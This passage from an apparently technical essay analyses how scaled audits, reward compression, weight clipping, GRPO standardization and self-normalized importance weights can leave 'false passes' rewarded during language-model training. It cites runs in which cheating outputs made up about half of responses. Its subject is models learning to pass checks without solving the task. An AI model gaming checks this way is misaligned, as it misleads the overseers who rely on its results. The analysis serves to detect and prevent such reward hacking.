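| min(x, 5) | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.050 | −0.031 |
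| x² | 1.800 | 10.000 | 0.103 | 2.050 |
| √x | 0.122 | 0.112 | −0.012 | −0.003 |
| log(1 + x) | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| tanh(x) | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.022 | −0.006 |

The square root gives an update in the wrong direction even under full auditing, because √0.3 ≈ 0.55 is more than half of √1. The logarithm and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off at 1, favour B under full auditing and A under sparse auditing. The logarithm's update changes sign at p = 0.225, where half of log(1 + 1/p) equals log(1 + 0.3/p).

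At p = 0.05, the scaled rewards of 6 and 20 are both so large that tanh is almost exactly 1 for each. Any bounded function does something similar. If f stays between −M and M, then

|r̃ − f(0)| = p |f(r/p) − f(0)| ≤ 2pM,

so the influence of audits shrinks to zero at least as fast as p does. In the correction form, the effective reward approaches f(c), and the trainer is left with a function of the cheap reward alone. With scaled audited rewards, a higher learning rate can restore the size of the update. It can't restore the difference between a reward of 0.3 and a reward of 1, because f has already given them nearly the same value.

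The logarithm is unbounded but has a milder version of the same problem. For r > 0,

log(1 + r/p) = log(1/p) + log(p + r).

The first term is the same for all positive rewards and grows as p falls. Lowering p therefore makes the update depend more on how often an output receives a positive reward and less on how large that reward is.

Pohlen and colleagues avoid some of this bias by applying a compressing function to an agent's estimate of total future reward and reversing it when they need the original scale. They prove that an increasing function leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment is deterministic, and that multiplying by a positive constant does so even in a random environment. Audits make the rewards random even if the environment isn't. Their function for positive z is √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.01z. In a one-step task with a reward of 1 and p = 0.05, the average compressed reward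 is 0.189. Reversing the compression gives about 0.40 instead of 1.

### Clipping the weights

The trainer can also limit the weight 1/p instead of the reward. With a weight limit w, an audited output gets r · min(1/p, w) and an unaudited one gets zero, so the effective reward is

r̃ = r · min(1, pw).

The multiplier doesn't depend on r, so if p is the same for all outputs, clipping the weight only shrinks the update. In the two-choice example with w = 5, the effective rewards are 0.075 for A and 0.125 for B. The expected update is 0.0125, which is a quarter of the correct size but has the correct sign, whereas a cap of 5 on the reward reverses the sign.

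If the audit probability p varies between outputs, a weight limit of w affects only outputs with p below 1/w. Suppose the expert audits A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.05. A weight limit of 5 leaves A's expected reward at 0.3 but reduces B's to 0.125, and the expected update becomes −0.044.

In the correction form, the limit shrinks only the difference between the true and cheap rewards. Writing m for min(1, pw), the effective reward is

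r̃ = (1 − m)c + mr,

a weighted average of the two. With p = 0.05 and w = 5, m is 0.25, so the false pass has an effective reward of 0.75. A constant audit probability therefore doesn't prevent a change of direction here.

Nomand and colleagues derive the same multiplier for their weights on pairs of responses. By default, each response has at least a 0.08 probability of being finished. Two independent responses at that minimum have a 0.0064 probability of both being finished, so the pair needs a weight of about 156. Capping the weight at 50, the largest limit they consider, would keep only 32% of such a pair's average contribution.

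Their minimum probability bounds the weights without adding bias because it changes the lottery's actual probabilities. Weight clipping leaves the lottery unchanged and only replaces small probabilities in the denominator with a larger number. If the true probability is p but the code divides by q, the expected value is multiplied by p/q.

Leaving out the division by p altogether is equivalent to a weight limit of 1. Li and colleagues tested this in their programming environment, where a pass earns 3.5, an ordinary failure earns 0.5 and a caught false pass gets −2.5. In one set of runs, the trainer audited each passing response with probability 0.33 and gave caught false passes −2.5 without any scaling. A false pass then had an effective reward of

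3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5 − 3.5) = 1.52,

about three times the reward for an ordinary failure. A model that couldn't solve a problem therefore still had a reason to cheat. To bring the average down to −2.5, a caught false pass would have had to receive about −14.7.

In the last ten of 40 training steps, false passes made up 46% to 56% of responses across three runs, compared with 53% in a run without audits. The effective reward is consistent with this failure but doesn't fully explain it, because the code also divided each reward by its group's standard deviation.

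## Dividing by a spread computed from the same rewards

Dividing by a group's standard deviation is part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples K outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ, where σ² = Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²/(K − 1).

The result, Aᵢ, is the output's standardized advantage. If all K rewards are equal, σ is zero and the code sets every advantage to zero. Some code divides the sum of squares by K instead of K − 1, which only multiplies all the advantages by the same factor.

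Subtracting the mean is linear in the rewards, and dividing by σ would be too if σ were a fixed number. But GRPO computes σ from the same rewards it divides, so the audit lottery changes both the numerator and the denominator.

### One false pass and one failure

Suppose a group contains one false pass and one failure (an output that the initial check rejects). In the arithmetic puzzles of Li and colleagues, a well-formed failure earns 0.2 and the false pass has a target of −0.8, so a full audit would rank the false pass below the failure. With the correction form and p = 0.28, the false pass gets 1.2 if the expert doesn't catch it and −5.94 if the expert does.

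| Case | Reward of the false pass | Its distance from the group mean | σ | Its standardized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not caught (probability 0.72) | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Caught (probability 0.28) | −5.94 | −3.07 | 4.34 | −0.71 |
| Average over the lottery | −0.8 | −0.50 | 1.73 | 0.31 |
| Full audit | −0.8 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Two unequal numbers always lie 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations from their mean, however far apart they are. The average standardized advantage of the false pass is therefore

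(1 − p)/√2 − p/√2 = (1 − 2p)/√2,

which is positive whenever p is below 1/2. Training then makes the false pass more likely, although its average reward is lower than the failure's. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because any reward below 0.2 gives a caught false pass the same −0.71. Dividing the correction by p has no effect here for the same reason.

Before the division, the average distance from the mean is −0.50, the same as under a full audit. By Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues, an audit's effect on centred advantages depends on the chance of catching each false pass multiplied by the change in its reward when caught. This product is −2 for both scaled and full audits.

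Standardizing divides the group's whole centred update by σ. Since σ is about six times as large when the expert catches the false pass, the outcome that contains the correction counts for only about a sixth as much as it should. Nomand and colleagues exclude this kind of division by a random quantity from their proof of unbiasedness.

### Four false passes in a group of eight

Li and colleagues also consider, with the same rewards and audit probability, a group of eight made up of four false passes and four failures. They measure the "advantage mass" on false passes, the sum of the false passes' advantages divided by K. A positive mass means the group's advantages favour false passes overall.

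The expected mass for false passes is +0.468 without any audit, +0.016 with scaled audits and −0.468 under a full audit. Scaled audits therefore remove most of the positive mass but don't make it negative. With centred advantages, scaled and full audits both give −0.25.

The table breaks the calculation down by the number of false passes that the expert catches.

| Caught | Probability | Advantage of a caught false pass | Advantage of an uncaught one | Advantage of a failure | Mass, standardized | Mass, centred |
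|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | – | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.468 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.418 | −2.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 | −0.083 | −0.196 |
| 2 | 0.244 | −1.60 | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.212 | −0.643 |
| 3 | 0.063 | −1.20 | 0.96 | 0.66 | −0.330 | −1.089 |
| 4 | 0.006 | −0.94 | – | 0.94 | −0.468 | −1.536 |

Each catch lowers the centred mass by the same 0.446, so the rare groups with three or four catches offset the common groups with none. Standardization shrinks the masses of those rare groups to about a third of their centred size but nearly doubles the mass of a group with no catches. The 27% of cases with no catch then contribute +0.126 to the average, and all the other cases together contribute −0.110.

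The average becomes negative when p reaches about 0.3. At p = 0.5, it is −0.132, a little over a quarter of its size under a full audit.

### Why the penalty stops growing

A standardized advantage can't be larger than (K − 1)/√K in either direction. To see why, suppose that one reward lies a distance e from the group mean. The distances of all K rewards add up to zero, so the other K − 1 must add up to −e. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all of them are equal, at −e/(K − 1) each. Hence

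(K − 1)σ² ≥ e² + e²/(K − 1) = e²K/(K − 1),

and so |e|/σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K.

For K = 8 the limit is 2.47. A single caught false pass with a reward of −5.94 has an advantage of −2.42, so a larger correction could hardly lower it further. The average effect of audits therefore shrinks with p, as it does for a bounded function of a single reward.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much individual audits can change the expected mass. In the group of eight, the change is at most 2 × 0.468 × (1 − (1 − p)⁴), whatever reward the code gives to a caught false pass. At p = 0.01, this is 0.037, so the mass stays above +0.43 and the update is almost the same as it would be without audits.

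The bound also affects the other outputs in the group, because advantages add up to zero and their positive advantages must balance the penalty. As the penalty grows, the differences among their rewards become negligible next to their distance from the caught output's reward, and each one's advantage approaches 1/√K, or 0.35 in a group of eight. A false pass that escaped the audit then gets nearly the same credit as a failure or a correct answer.

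Centring also gives credit to other outputs, because a very low reward reduces the group mean and so raises every other output's advantage. However, it keeps the full penalty for the output the expert catches. A false pass therefore gains credit when the expert catches a different one, but still loses the right amount, on average, when the expert catches it.

### Auditing outputs singly or together

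Standardizing advantages, unlike only centring them, makes the expected update depend on whether the expert audits outputs individually or in whole groups. Auditing the group of eight as a whole with probability 0.28 gives an expected mass of 0.72 × 0.468 − 0.28 × 0.468 = +0.206, compared with +0.016 for individual scaled audits.

The difference arises because the standardized masses in the table don't change linearly from row to row. Auditing the whole group gives a weighted average of the first and last rows. Auditing individually also produces the rows in between, where the mass lies below the straight line joining the two ends, though it can lie above that line for some penalties.

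Li and colleagues illustrate both cases with a group of sixteen outputs from their programming environment: eight false passes, two correct answers and six failures. A pass earns 3.5, a failure earns 0.5, and p = 0.4. The code gives caught false passes a fixed, unscaled reward. If that reward is 0, auditing whole groups gives a mass of 0.116 and auditing individually gives 0.132, so whole groups work better. If the reward is −11.5, the mass is 0.033 for whole groups and −0.149 for individual audits, so individual audits work better.

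### A steady reward against a gamble

Standardization can cause the same problem even without audits. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) studies a policy that chooses between A and B with probability 1/2 each. A always gets a reward of 0.9. B gets 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The true gradient for B's logit is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.025, so training should move the policy toward A.

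Gupta studies caching, which saves work by reusing a tool's earlier result when an AI agent in training repeats a call. If the tool's results are random, all the outputs in a group that pick B share one draw instead of getting independent ones, though each still has a 0.8 chance of success.

| Group size | Standardized, independent draws | Standardized, one shared draw | Centred, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
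| 2 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.242 | −0.0188 |
| 8 | 0.112 | 0.278 | −0.0219 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.290 | −0.0234 |
| 32 | −0.060 | 0.295 | −0.0242 |
| 64 | −0.079 | 0.298 | −0.0246 |

With independent draws, the standardized update has the wrong sign in groups of up to 16 and the right sign in groups of 32 and 64. In a small group, all the Bs often succeed. The rewards are then 1 and 0.9, so σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns a gap of 0.1 into a full-sized advantage for B. When a B fails, σ is much larger, so the division shrinks the failed B's negative advantage. In a large group, the share of failed Bs is always close to 20%, so σ is nearly constant.

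A shared draw removes this protection. The group then contains only two different rewards, as in the group of one false pass and one failure, so dividing by σ cancels the size of the gap between them. Gupta proves that the expected update is proportional to the probability that B beats A minus the probability that it loses. Here this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the update has the wrong sign at every group size. The centred update keeps the gap sizes, and 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1 has the correct sign.

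This example becomes an audit problem if A is a failure worth 0.2, B is a false pass, and p = 0.2. A false pass gets 1.2 if it escapes and 1.2 − 2/0.2 = −8.8 if the expert catches it. Adding 8.8 to every reward and dividing by 10 turns 1.2, 0.2 and −8.8 into 1, 0.9 and 0, which are Gupta's rewards. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group doesn't change their standardized advantages, so the two problems have identical updates.

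With a shared draw, the expert audits either all the false passes in a group or none of them. The expected update is then proportional to 1 − 2p, so it favours false passes for any p below 1/2, however large the group. With independent audits, the expected update has the right sign in large enough groups, but the required size grows quickly as p falls. With p = 0.05 and the same rewards, the expected update for a group of half false passes and half failures still has the wrong sign at 64 outputs, and the group needs roughly 100 to correct it. Li and colleagues train with groups of 8 and 16.

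In the earlier example of a policy with two choices, A is always worth 0.3, and B is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. If every reward is audited and groups have two samples, B beats A half the time and loses half the time, so the expected standardized update is zero even though B is better on average. The lottery can make this error worse. With p = 0.05 and scaled audited rewards, B has the higher reward in 2.5% of pairs containing both choices and the lower one in about 4.9%, so the update favours A.

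Gupta calculated the expected updates exactly for 540 settings of group size, action probability and rewards. Standardization gave the expected update the wrong sign in 54 settings with independent draws and in 108 with shared draws, but centring never did. Gupta chose the settings to expose the mechanism, so these proportions don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, and did not train a language model.

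Most code adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 left Gupta's counts unchanged. A constant much larger than σ would make the denominator almost fixed and remove most of the bias, but it would also remove most of the standardization.

Forecasting is a natural case of a shared draw. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a model predicts the probability of an event, and one outcome determines the rewards of all the predictions in a group. Without the division by σ, the expected advantage is proportional to the true one. But the standard deviation of the rewards depends on whether the event happened, so dividing by it weights the two outcomes differently. The derivation assumes large groups, so this bias, like Gupta's, doesn't disappear as the group grows. The paper attributes overconfident predictions to this bias.

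### Correcting a noisy check

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, try to undo the errors of an automatic check. True rewards are 0 or 1. The check accepts a wrong output with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻. If these rates are known, the corrected reward

(observed reward − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

equals the true reward on average.

Scaled audited rewards are a special case. An unaudited success gets 0, as if a check had wrongly rejected it, so ρ⁻ = 1 − p and ρ⁺ = 0. The corrected reward is Zr/p.

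The correction exactly recovers the gradient for true rewards when advantages are centred, but it has no effect when they are standardized, because it shifts and rescales every reward in the group in the same way and standardization cancels both changes. Code that standardizes Zr/p therefore makes the same update as code that standardizes Zr, provided p is the same for every output.

El Mansouri and colleagues calculate the effect of the uncorrected noise when the denominator is the prompt's exact standard deviation. The noise then only shrinks each prompt's gradient, by a factor that depends on the prompt's success rate. For audits with p = 0.05, their formula gives a factor of 0.21 for a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.07 for one it solves 90% of the time. Compared with a full audit, sparse audits therefore give hard prompts more weight relative to easy ones.

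To correct this, they estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting the variance that the noise adds from the variance of the corrected rewards. This estimate is unbiased, but its square root is not, because the square root is concave. The estimate also comes from the same rewards as the numerator. For both reasons, they claim only that this version is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the variance estimate becomes precise.

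That condition fails badly when audits are sparse. In a group of eight with p = 0.05, the estimated variance is 0 if the expert finds no successes, 2.5 if the expert finds one, and −9.3 if the expert finds two, although the true variance of 0/1 rewards can't exceed 0.25. The method replaces negative estimates with a small positive number, and dividing by that number's square root would make the group's update very large.

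The noise in their own experiments is milder. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using standardized advantages and two different reward models. Correcting the rewards and the denominator raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other.

Correcting only the rewards gave 72.8% and 73.1%. The paper interprets the fall from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that both corrections are necessary. But by its own argument, correcting only the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so the 3.7-point fall more likely reflects variation between runs. This fall is larger than either gain from the full correction.

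### A bias with a different target

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the result that centring is harmless. Its main theorem is that centred advantages, without division by σ or an audit lottery, are too low on average for prompts that the policy solves less than half the time, and too high for prompts that it solves more often.

The theorem applies only to groups with at least one success and one failure. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Yang and colleagues state that the average error over all groups is zero, and that the bias appears when they leave out these groups.

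If a prompt has a 10% success rate and the group size is eight, about 43% of groups contain no success. The average success rate in the remaining groups is 17.6%, so subtracting the group mean takes away too much. In these groups, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79, compared with 0.9 if the code subtracted the true success rate, and a wrong answer gets −0.17 instead of −0.1.

The policy gradient requires the product of advantage and score to have the correct average over all groups, including those that contribute zero, so each advantage within a selected set of groups need not be correct. That average is (K − 1)/K of the policy gradient, or 7/8 here. The same factor explains why the correct answer's advantage is 0.79, which is 7/8 of 0.9.

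Leaving out groups does change the expected gradient if the trainer then averages over only those that remain. This divides the prompt's expected gradient by the chance that a group remains, which multiplies it by about 1.76 at a success rate of 10% and by 1.01 at 50%. Hard prompts then get more weight than they would in the policy gradient, whereas Yang and colleagues infer from their theorem that the policy may learn too little from them. Their method changes the weights according to estimated difficulty, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Such a gain is possible even if the original gradient is unbiased, because a different weighting of prompts may train better.

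The appendix of *REINFORCE++* (2025) likewise proves, for normally distributed rewards, that the standardized advantage of an individual output is biased at every finite group size. The bias is relative to the output's reward minus the true mean. But dividing by σ changes the units, so the two quantities would generally differ even if the standardized advantage were computed with the true mean and standard deviation.

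Yang and colleagues also prove that standardization doesn't remove the bias they identify. For very hard prompts, the limit on standardized advantages explains why. Their variance divides by K, so the limit is √(K − 1), or 2.65 for eight outputs. At a success rate of 10%, a correct answer should have a standardized advantage of 0.9/√(0.1 × 0.9) = 3, which no group of eight can produce.

Sparse audits make groups with equal rewards much more common. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, with p = 0.05, about 82% of groups of eight contain no audited success, so all their scaled rewards are zero. With centred advantages, the rewards of 20 in the other 18% of groups make up for this on average, but standardizing caps the advantage of an audited success at 2.47.

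## Ratio estimators and self-normalized weights

Training code can divide by random numbers other than a group's standard deviation, such as the number of audits in a batch. Scaled audited rewards are noisy partly because the lottery picks more outputs in some batches than in others. Dividing by the actual number of audits instead of the expected number removes that part of the noise.

Suppose a batch contains 100 outputs, all worth 1, and p = 0.05, so the expert audits five outputs on average. The mean scaled reward is 8 × 20/100 = 1.6 if the lottery picks eight outputs and 0.6 if it picks three. The standard deviation of this Horvitz–Thompson mean is √(19/100) ≈ 0.44, even though every audit gives the same result. The plain average of the audited rewards is always 1 unless the lottery picks no outputs, which happens 0.6% of the time.

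To allow for different audit probabilities, write pᵢ for the audit probability of output i and wᵢ = Zᵢ/pᵢ for its weight. The two estimates are

Horvitz–Thompson: (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ
self-normalized: Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Survey statisticians also call the self-normalized estimator the Hájek estimator. It divides by the sum of the weights, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by n. The sum equals n on average but varies from batch to batch. Adding a constant to every reward raises the self-normalized estimate by exactly that constant, but it raises the Horvitz–Thompson estimate by the constant times the sum of the weights divided by n.

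How much noise this removes depends on the rewards. When p is the same for all outputs and the batch is large, self-normalizing replaces the mean squared reward in the estimator's variance with the variance of the rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, this cuts the estimator's variance by 90% if nine in ten outputs succeed, but by only 10% if one in ten does.

### The exact bias of a ratio

Write the estimate as T = N/D, where N = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ and D = (1/n) Σ wᵢ. Since TD = N, the rule for the average of a product gives

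E[N] = E[TD] = E[T] E[D] + Cov(T, D),

and dividing by E[D] gives the bias:

E[T] − E[N]/E[D] = −Cov(T, D)/E[D].

This holds for any random denominator, including a group's standard deviation. It also holds for batches without audits, because N and D are both zero and TD = N for any value the code assigns to T.

The estimate is too high on average if it tends to be high when the denominator is low. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so the bias is at most the standard deviation of T times that of D, divided by E[D]. In the batch of 100 above, D has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the bias of any self-normalized estimate from such a batch is at most 44% of the estimate's standard deviation. With 10,000 outputs, it is at most 4.4%.

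### One audit probability for every output

If all outputs have the same p and the audits are independent, the bias is much smaller than that limit. When k outputs are audited, every set of k outputs is equally likely to be the audited set, and the self-normalized estimate is the average reward over that set. Averaged over all such sets, the estimate equals the average reward over the whole batch. This holds for every k from 1 to n, so the estimate is unbiased given at least one audit. The same argument applies if the code averages reward times score, so given at least one audit, the mean of the self-normalized update Σ wᵢrᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ is the full-audit update (1/n) Σ rᵢsᵢ.

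If the code makes no update when a batch has no audits, the expected update shrinks by a fraction equal to the probability of such a batch, (1 − p)ⁿ, whereas the expected Horvitz–Thompson update doesn't shrink. With p = 0.05, the reduction is 36% for 20 outputs and 0.6% for 100.

Like the shrinkage from subtracting the group mean, this changes the direction of the total update only if it differs between prompts, as when the expert audits some prompts more than others. A group of eight keeps 34% of its expected update at p = 0.05 and 83% at p = 0.2, so a prompt audited at the higher rate gets about two and a half times as much influence as it should, relative to one audited at the lower rate. The trainer can correct this exactly by dividing each group's update by 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is a known constant.

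Another solution is to audit a fixed number of outputs, chosen at random. If the expert always audits 5 of 100, the two estimators are identical and no batch is empty, so the trainer gets the lower noise without any bias.

Some code uses the self-normalized mean reward as its objective and differentiates it. Each weight then also contains the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. At the first update this ratio is 1 and its gradient is the score, so the gradient of wᵢ is wᵢsᵢ, and the quotient rule gives

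Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂)sᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where r̂ is the self-normalized mean reward. The division has introduced a baseline. With one p and k audits, the result is (k − 1)/k of the update with the correct scale, for the same reason that subtracting a group mean leaves (K − 1)/K of it. A single audited output equals its own baseline and contributes nothing. With 20 outputs and p = 0.05, most batches have at most one audit, and the expected update is only about 15% of the full-audit update from the same code. Its direction is still correct.

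### Unequal audit probabilities

If the expert audits suspicious outputs more often, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate stays unbiased, but the self-normalized estimate can become biased. For example, suppose the expert audits two outputs, worth 1 and 0, independently with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Their weights when audited are then 2 and 10.

| Audited | Probability | Horvitz–Thompson | Self-normalized |
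|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output worth 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the output worth 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.05 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0 | – |

The true mean and the average Horvitz–Thompson estimate are both 0.5. The average self-normalized estimate, given at least one audit, is (0.45 + 0.05 × 0.167)/0.55 = 0.833. If the code records zero for batches with no audits, the average falls to 0.458, which is close to 0.5 only because two errors nearly cancel.

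The problem is that an output's weight doesn't matter when it is the only one audited. A weight of 2 and a weight of 10 both become 1 after the division. In general, if W is the total weight of the other audited outputs, the average share that output i gets in the estimate is

E[1/(1/pᵢ + W)],

counting empty batches as zero. For the Horvitz–Thompson estimate this share is always 1/n. With self-normalized weights, a rarely audited output has a large 1/pᵢ, which increases the denominator precisely when the output appears. If the audits are independent, outputs with a higher audit probability always get a larger average share.

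This can reverse an update. In the example of a policy with two choices, suppose a batch contains one A, worth 0.3, and one successful B, worth 1. Their scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the full-audit update to B's logit is ½ × (−0.15 + 0.5) = 0.175. If the expert audits A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, the average shares are 0.833 and 0.167 given at least one audit, and the expected update is

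0.833 × (−0.15) + 0.167 × 0.5 = −0.042.

The correction form can have the same error if the code self-normalizes the corrections. Suppose a genuine pass and a false pass both get a cheap reward of 1, and the expert audits them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The false pass's cheap reward adds 0.5 to the batch average, so the average correction should be −0.5. It is only −0.167, so the false pass keeps two thirds of its undeserved credit. If the expert instead suspects the false pass and the probabilities are swapped, the average correction is −0.833, and the false pass gets a penalty that a full audit would not give it.

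### How the bias shrinks in a large batch

The general theory comes from importance sampling, a method for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Often the user can calculate this ratio only up to an unknown constant factor. Self-normalization is necessary in those cases, because dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the constant, but it is optional for audits, where the trainer knows every audit probability.

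Let the weights have mean 1, and let μ be the true mean. The leading term of the bias follows from the exact formula. Because TD = N,

T − μ = (N − μD) − (T − μ)(D − 1).

Multiplying by D − 1 and averaging gives

Cov(T, D) = E[(N − μD)(D − 1)] − E[(T − μ)(D − 1)²].

The last term is the average of a product of three small errors, each of order 1/√n, so it shrinks faster than 1/n. In the other term, different outputs are independent and contribute nothing jointly, which leaves E[w²(r − μ)]/n. The bias is therefore

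E[T] − μ ≈ −(1/n) E[w²(r − μ)].

Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2026) prove in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* that the bias is exactly of order 1/n whenever this average isn't zero. Their theorem assumes that every weight is positive, but an unaudited output has a weight of zero. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption if rewards and weights are bounded, because TD = N holds in empty batches too.

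The leading term of the variance is E[w²(r − μ)²]/n, so the variance, like the bias, is of order 1/n. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, which is only of order 1/n². In a single, sufficiently large batch, nearly all of the error therefore comes from sampling noise.

For audits, the average of w² for an output is 1/pᵢ, so the leading bias is −1/n times the average of (rᵢ − μ)/pᵢ. If all outputs have the same p, this is zero, which matches the exact result. Suppose instead that half the outputs in a batch have reward 1 and audit probability 0.5, and the other half have reward 0 and audit probability 0.1. The formula gives −(1/n) × ½ × (0.5/0.5 − 0.5/0.1) = 2/n. The table compares this with the exact bias, given at least one audit. The last column uses As and successful Bs in place of these two kinds of output, and the correct update there is 0.175.

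| Outputs in the ratio | Mean estimate (correct: 0.5) | Exact bias | 2/n | Expected update to B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 1.000 | −0.042 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.298 | 0.500 | −0.019 |
| 8 | 0.732 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.521 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

The formula is useless for two outputs, where it predicts a mean of 1.5, but it is reasonably accurate from about eight. With eight outputs, the update also has the correct sign, but it is still only a seventh of the correct value.

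Self-normalizing increases the noise in this batch. Its leading-order variance over the audit lottery is 1.25/n, compared with 0.5/n for the Horvitz–Thompson mean. An output worth 0 adds no noise to the Horvitz–Thompson mean, but its weight of 10 enters the denominator of the self-normalized mean and changes that estimate substantially.

### Bounds for a finite batch

The leading terms describe large batches and leave open how large is large enough. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove limits that hold for every n. They depend on one number,

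ρ = E[w²]/E[w]²,

which is 1 when all weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. For any quantity between −1 and 1,

|bias| ≤ 12ρ/n and mean squared error ≤ 4ρ/n.

With audits, ρ is the average of 1/pᵢ, or 1/p if every output has the same p. The estimate and the target both lie between −1 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 2, and a limit on the bias is informative only if it is below 2. This requires n to be greater than 6ρ. At p = 0.05, that means more than 120 outputs, or about six expected audits.

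The limit on the bias is loose because it has to hold for the worst possible rewards. In the example with audit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, ρ is 6, so for 100 outputs the limit is 0.72, while the bias is about 0.02. The limit also stays above zero when p is constant, even though the bias is then zero, because it doesn't account for how rewards relate to weights.

In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) derive another limit on the bias, √((ρ − 1)/n). It shrinks more slowly than 12ρ/n as n grows, but for ρ = 6 it is lower until the batch has more than about 1,000 outputs. With 100 outputs, it is 0.22. Their limit on the mean squared error, (4ρ − 2)/n, is almost the same as that of Agapiou and colleagues.

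A trainer can monitor how uneven the weights are through the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ². This equals the number of audits when all outputs have the same audit probability p, and is smaller when the probabilities differ. If the expert audits 25 outputs with a weight of 2 and 5 with a weight of 10, the effective sample size is 100²/600 ≈ 17, although there are 30 audits. In large batches it approaches n/ρ, which is also about 17 for 100 outputs and ρ = 6.

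### Heavy-tailed weights

These results fail if ρ is infinite. Audit weights are bounded if every audit probability is at least some positive minimum, but an automatic rule for setting the probabilities may not enforce one. Suppose each output's audit probability p is the square of a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expert then audits a third of all outputs on average, but the average of 1/p is infinite because a few outputs have almost no chance of an audit and enormous weights if they are audited.

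The Horvitz–Thompson mean can then have infinite variance. Metelli and colleagues point out that self-normalizing prevents this, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest reward. But the self-normalized mean converges slowly for weights with this kind of tail. The results that Agapiou and colleagues review imply that its effective sample size grows roughly like √n instead of n, so a hundred times as many outputs increase it only about tenfold.

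Deligiannidis and colleagues show that if the rewards are bounded and E[wᵃ] is finite for some a between 1 and 2, the mean absolute error falls at least as fast as n^(−(a − 1)/a). In the example, a can be anything below 1.5, so the bound shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/3). Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many outputs, compared with 100 times for ordinary weights.

A minimum audit probability prevents this. Nomand and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.08 for finishing a response. If an expert used the same minimum for audits, ρ would be at most 12.5.

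Weights that correct for an older policy are harder to control. An output's ratio of new to old probability is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the tokens' ratios are independent and each has a ρ of 1.01, an output of 1,000 tokens has a ρ of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A batch of 21,000 such outputs has an effective sample size of about one. Without assuming independence, Metelli and colleagues prove that ρ is at most the largest ρ of any single step raised to the power of the number of steps.

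### Averaging many small ratios

The n in these formulas is the number of outputs inside one ratio, so averaging more ratios doesn't reduce the bias. Similarly, a larger batch doesn't reduce the bias from limiting individual rewards. In the example above, the average of separate ratios from 1,000 groups of eight outputs still has a bias of 0.232. Summing the numerators and denominators separately across all the groups, then dividing once, reduces the bias to about 2/8,000 = 0.00025.

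The trainer can't pool different training steps in this way, because each step changes the policy. A bias that is negligible in one update can therefore become the main source of error over many updates. With 100 outputs per update, the self-normalized mean in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.12 over the lottery and a bias of 0.021. Averaging 100 such estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 0.012 but leaves the bias at 0.021.

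Deligiannidis and colleagues consider the case where one can choose both the size n of each ratio and the number of ratios. If the bias of each ratio is of order 1/n, the best division of a total budget C gives a mean squared error of order C^(−2/3), while unbiased estimates achieve 1/C. Reducing the mean squared error tenfold then takes about 32 times the budget, compared with 10 times for unbiased estimates. They also review work on biased gradients, where the bias can leave a permanent error in the trained model, slow training down or have no significant effect, depending on its size.

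### Reducing the bias with the same samples

The ratio identity suggests a way to remove the bias. If batches were drawn with probability proportional to their denominator D, instead of with equal probability, the average estimate would be E[DT]/E[D] = E[N]/E[D], which is the correct value.

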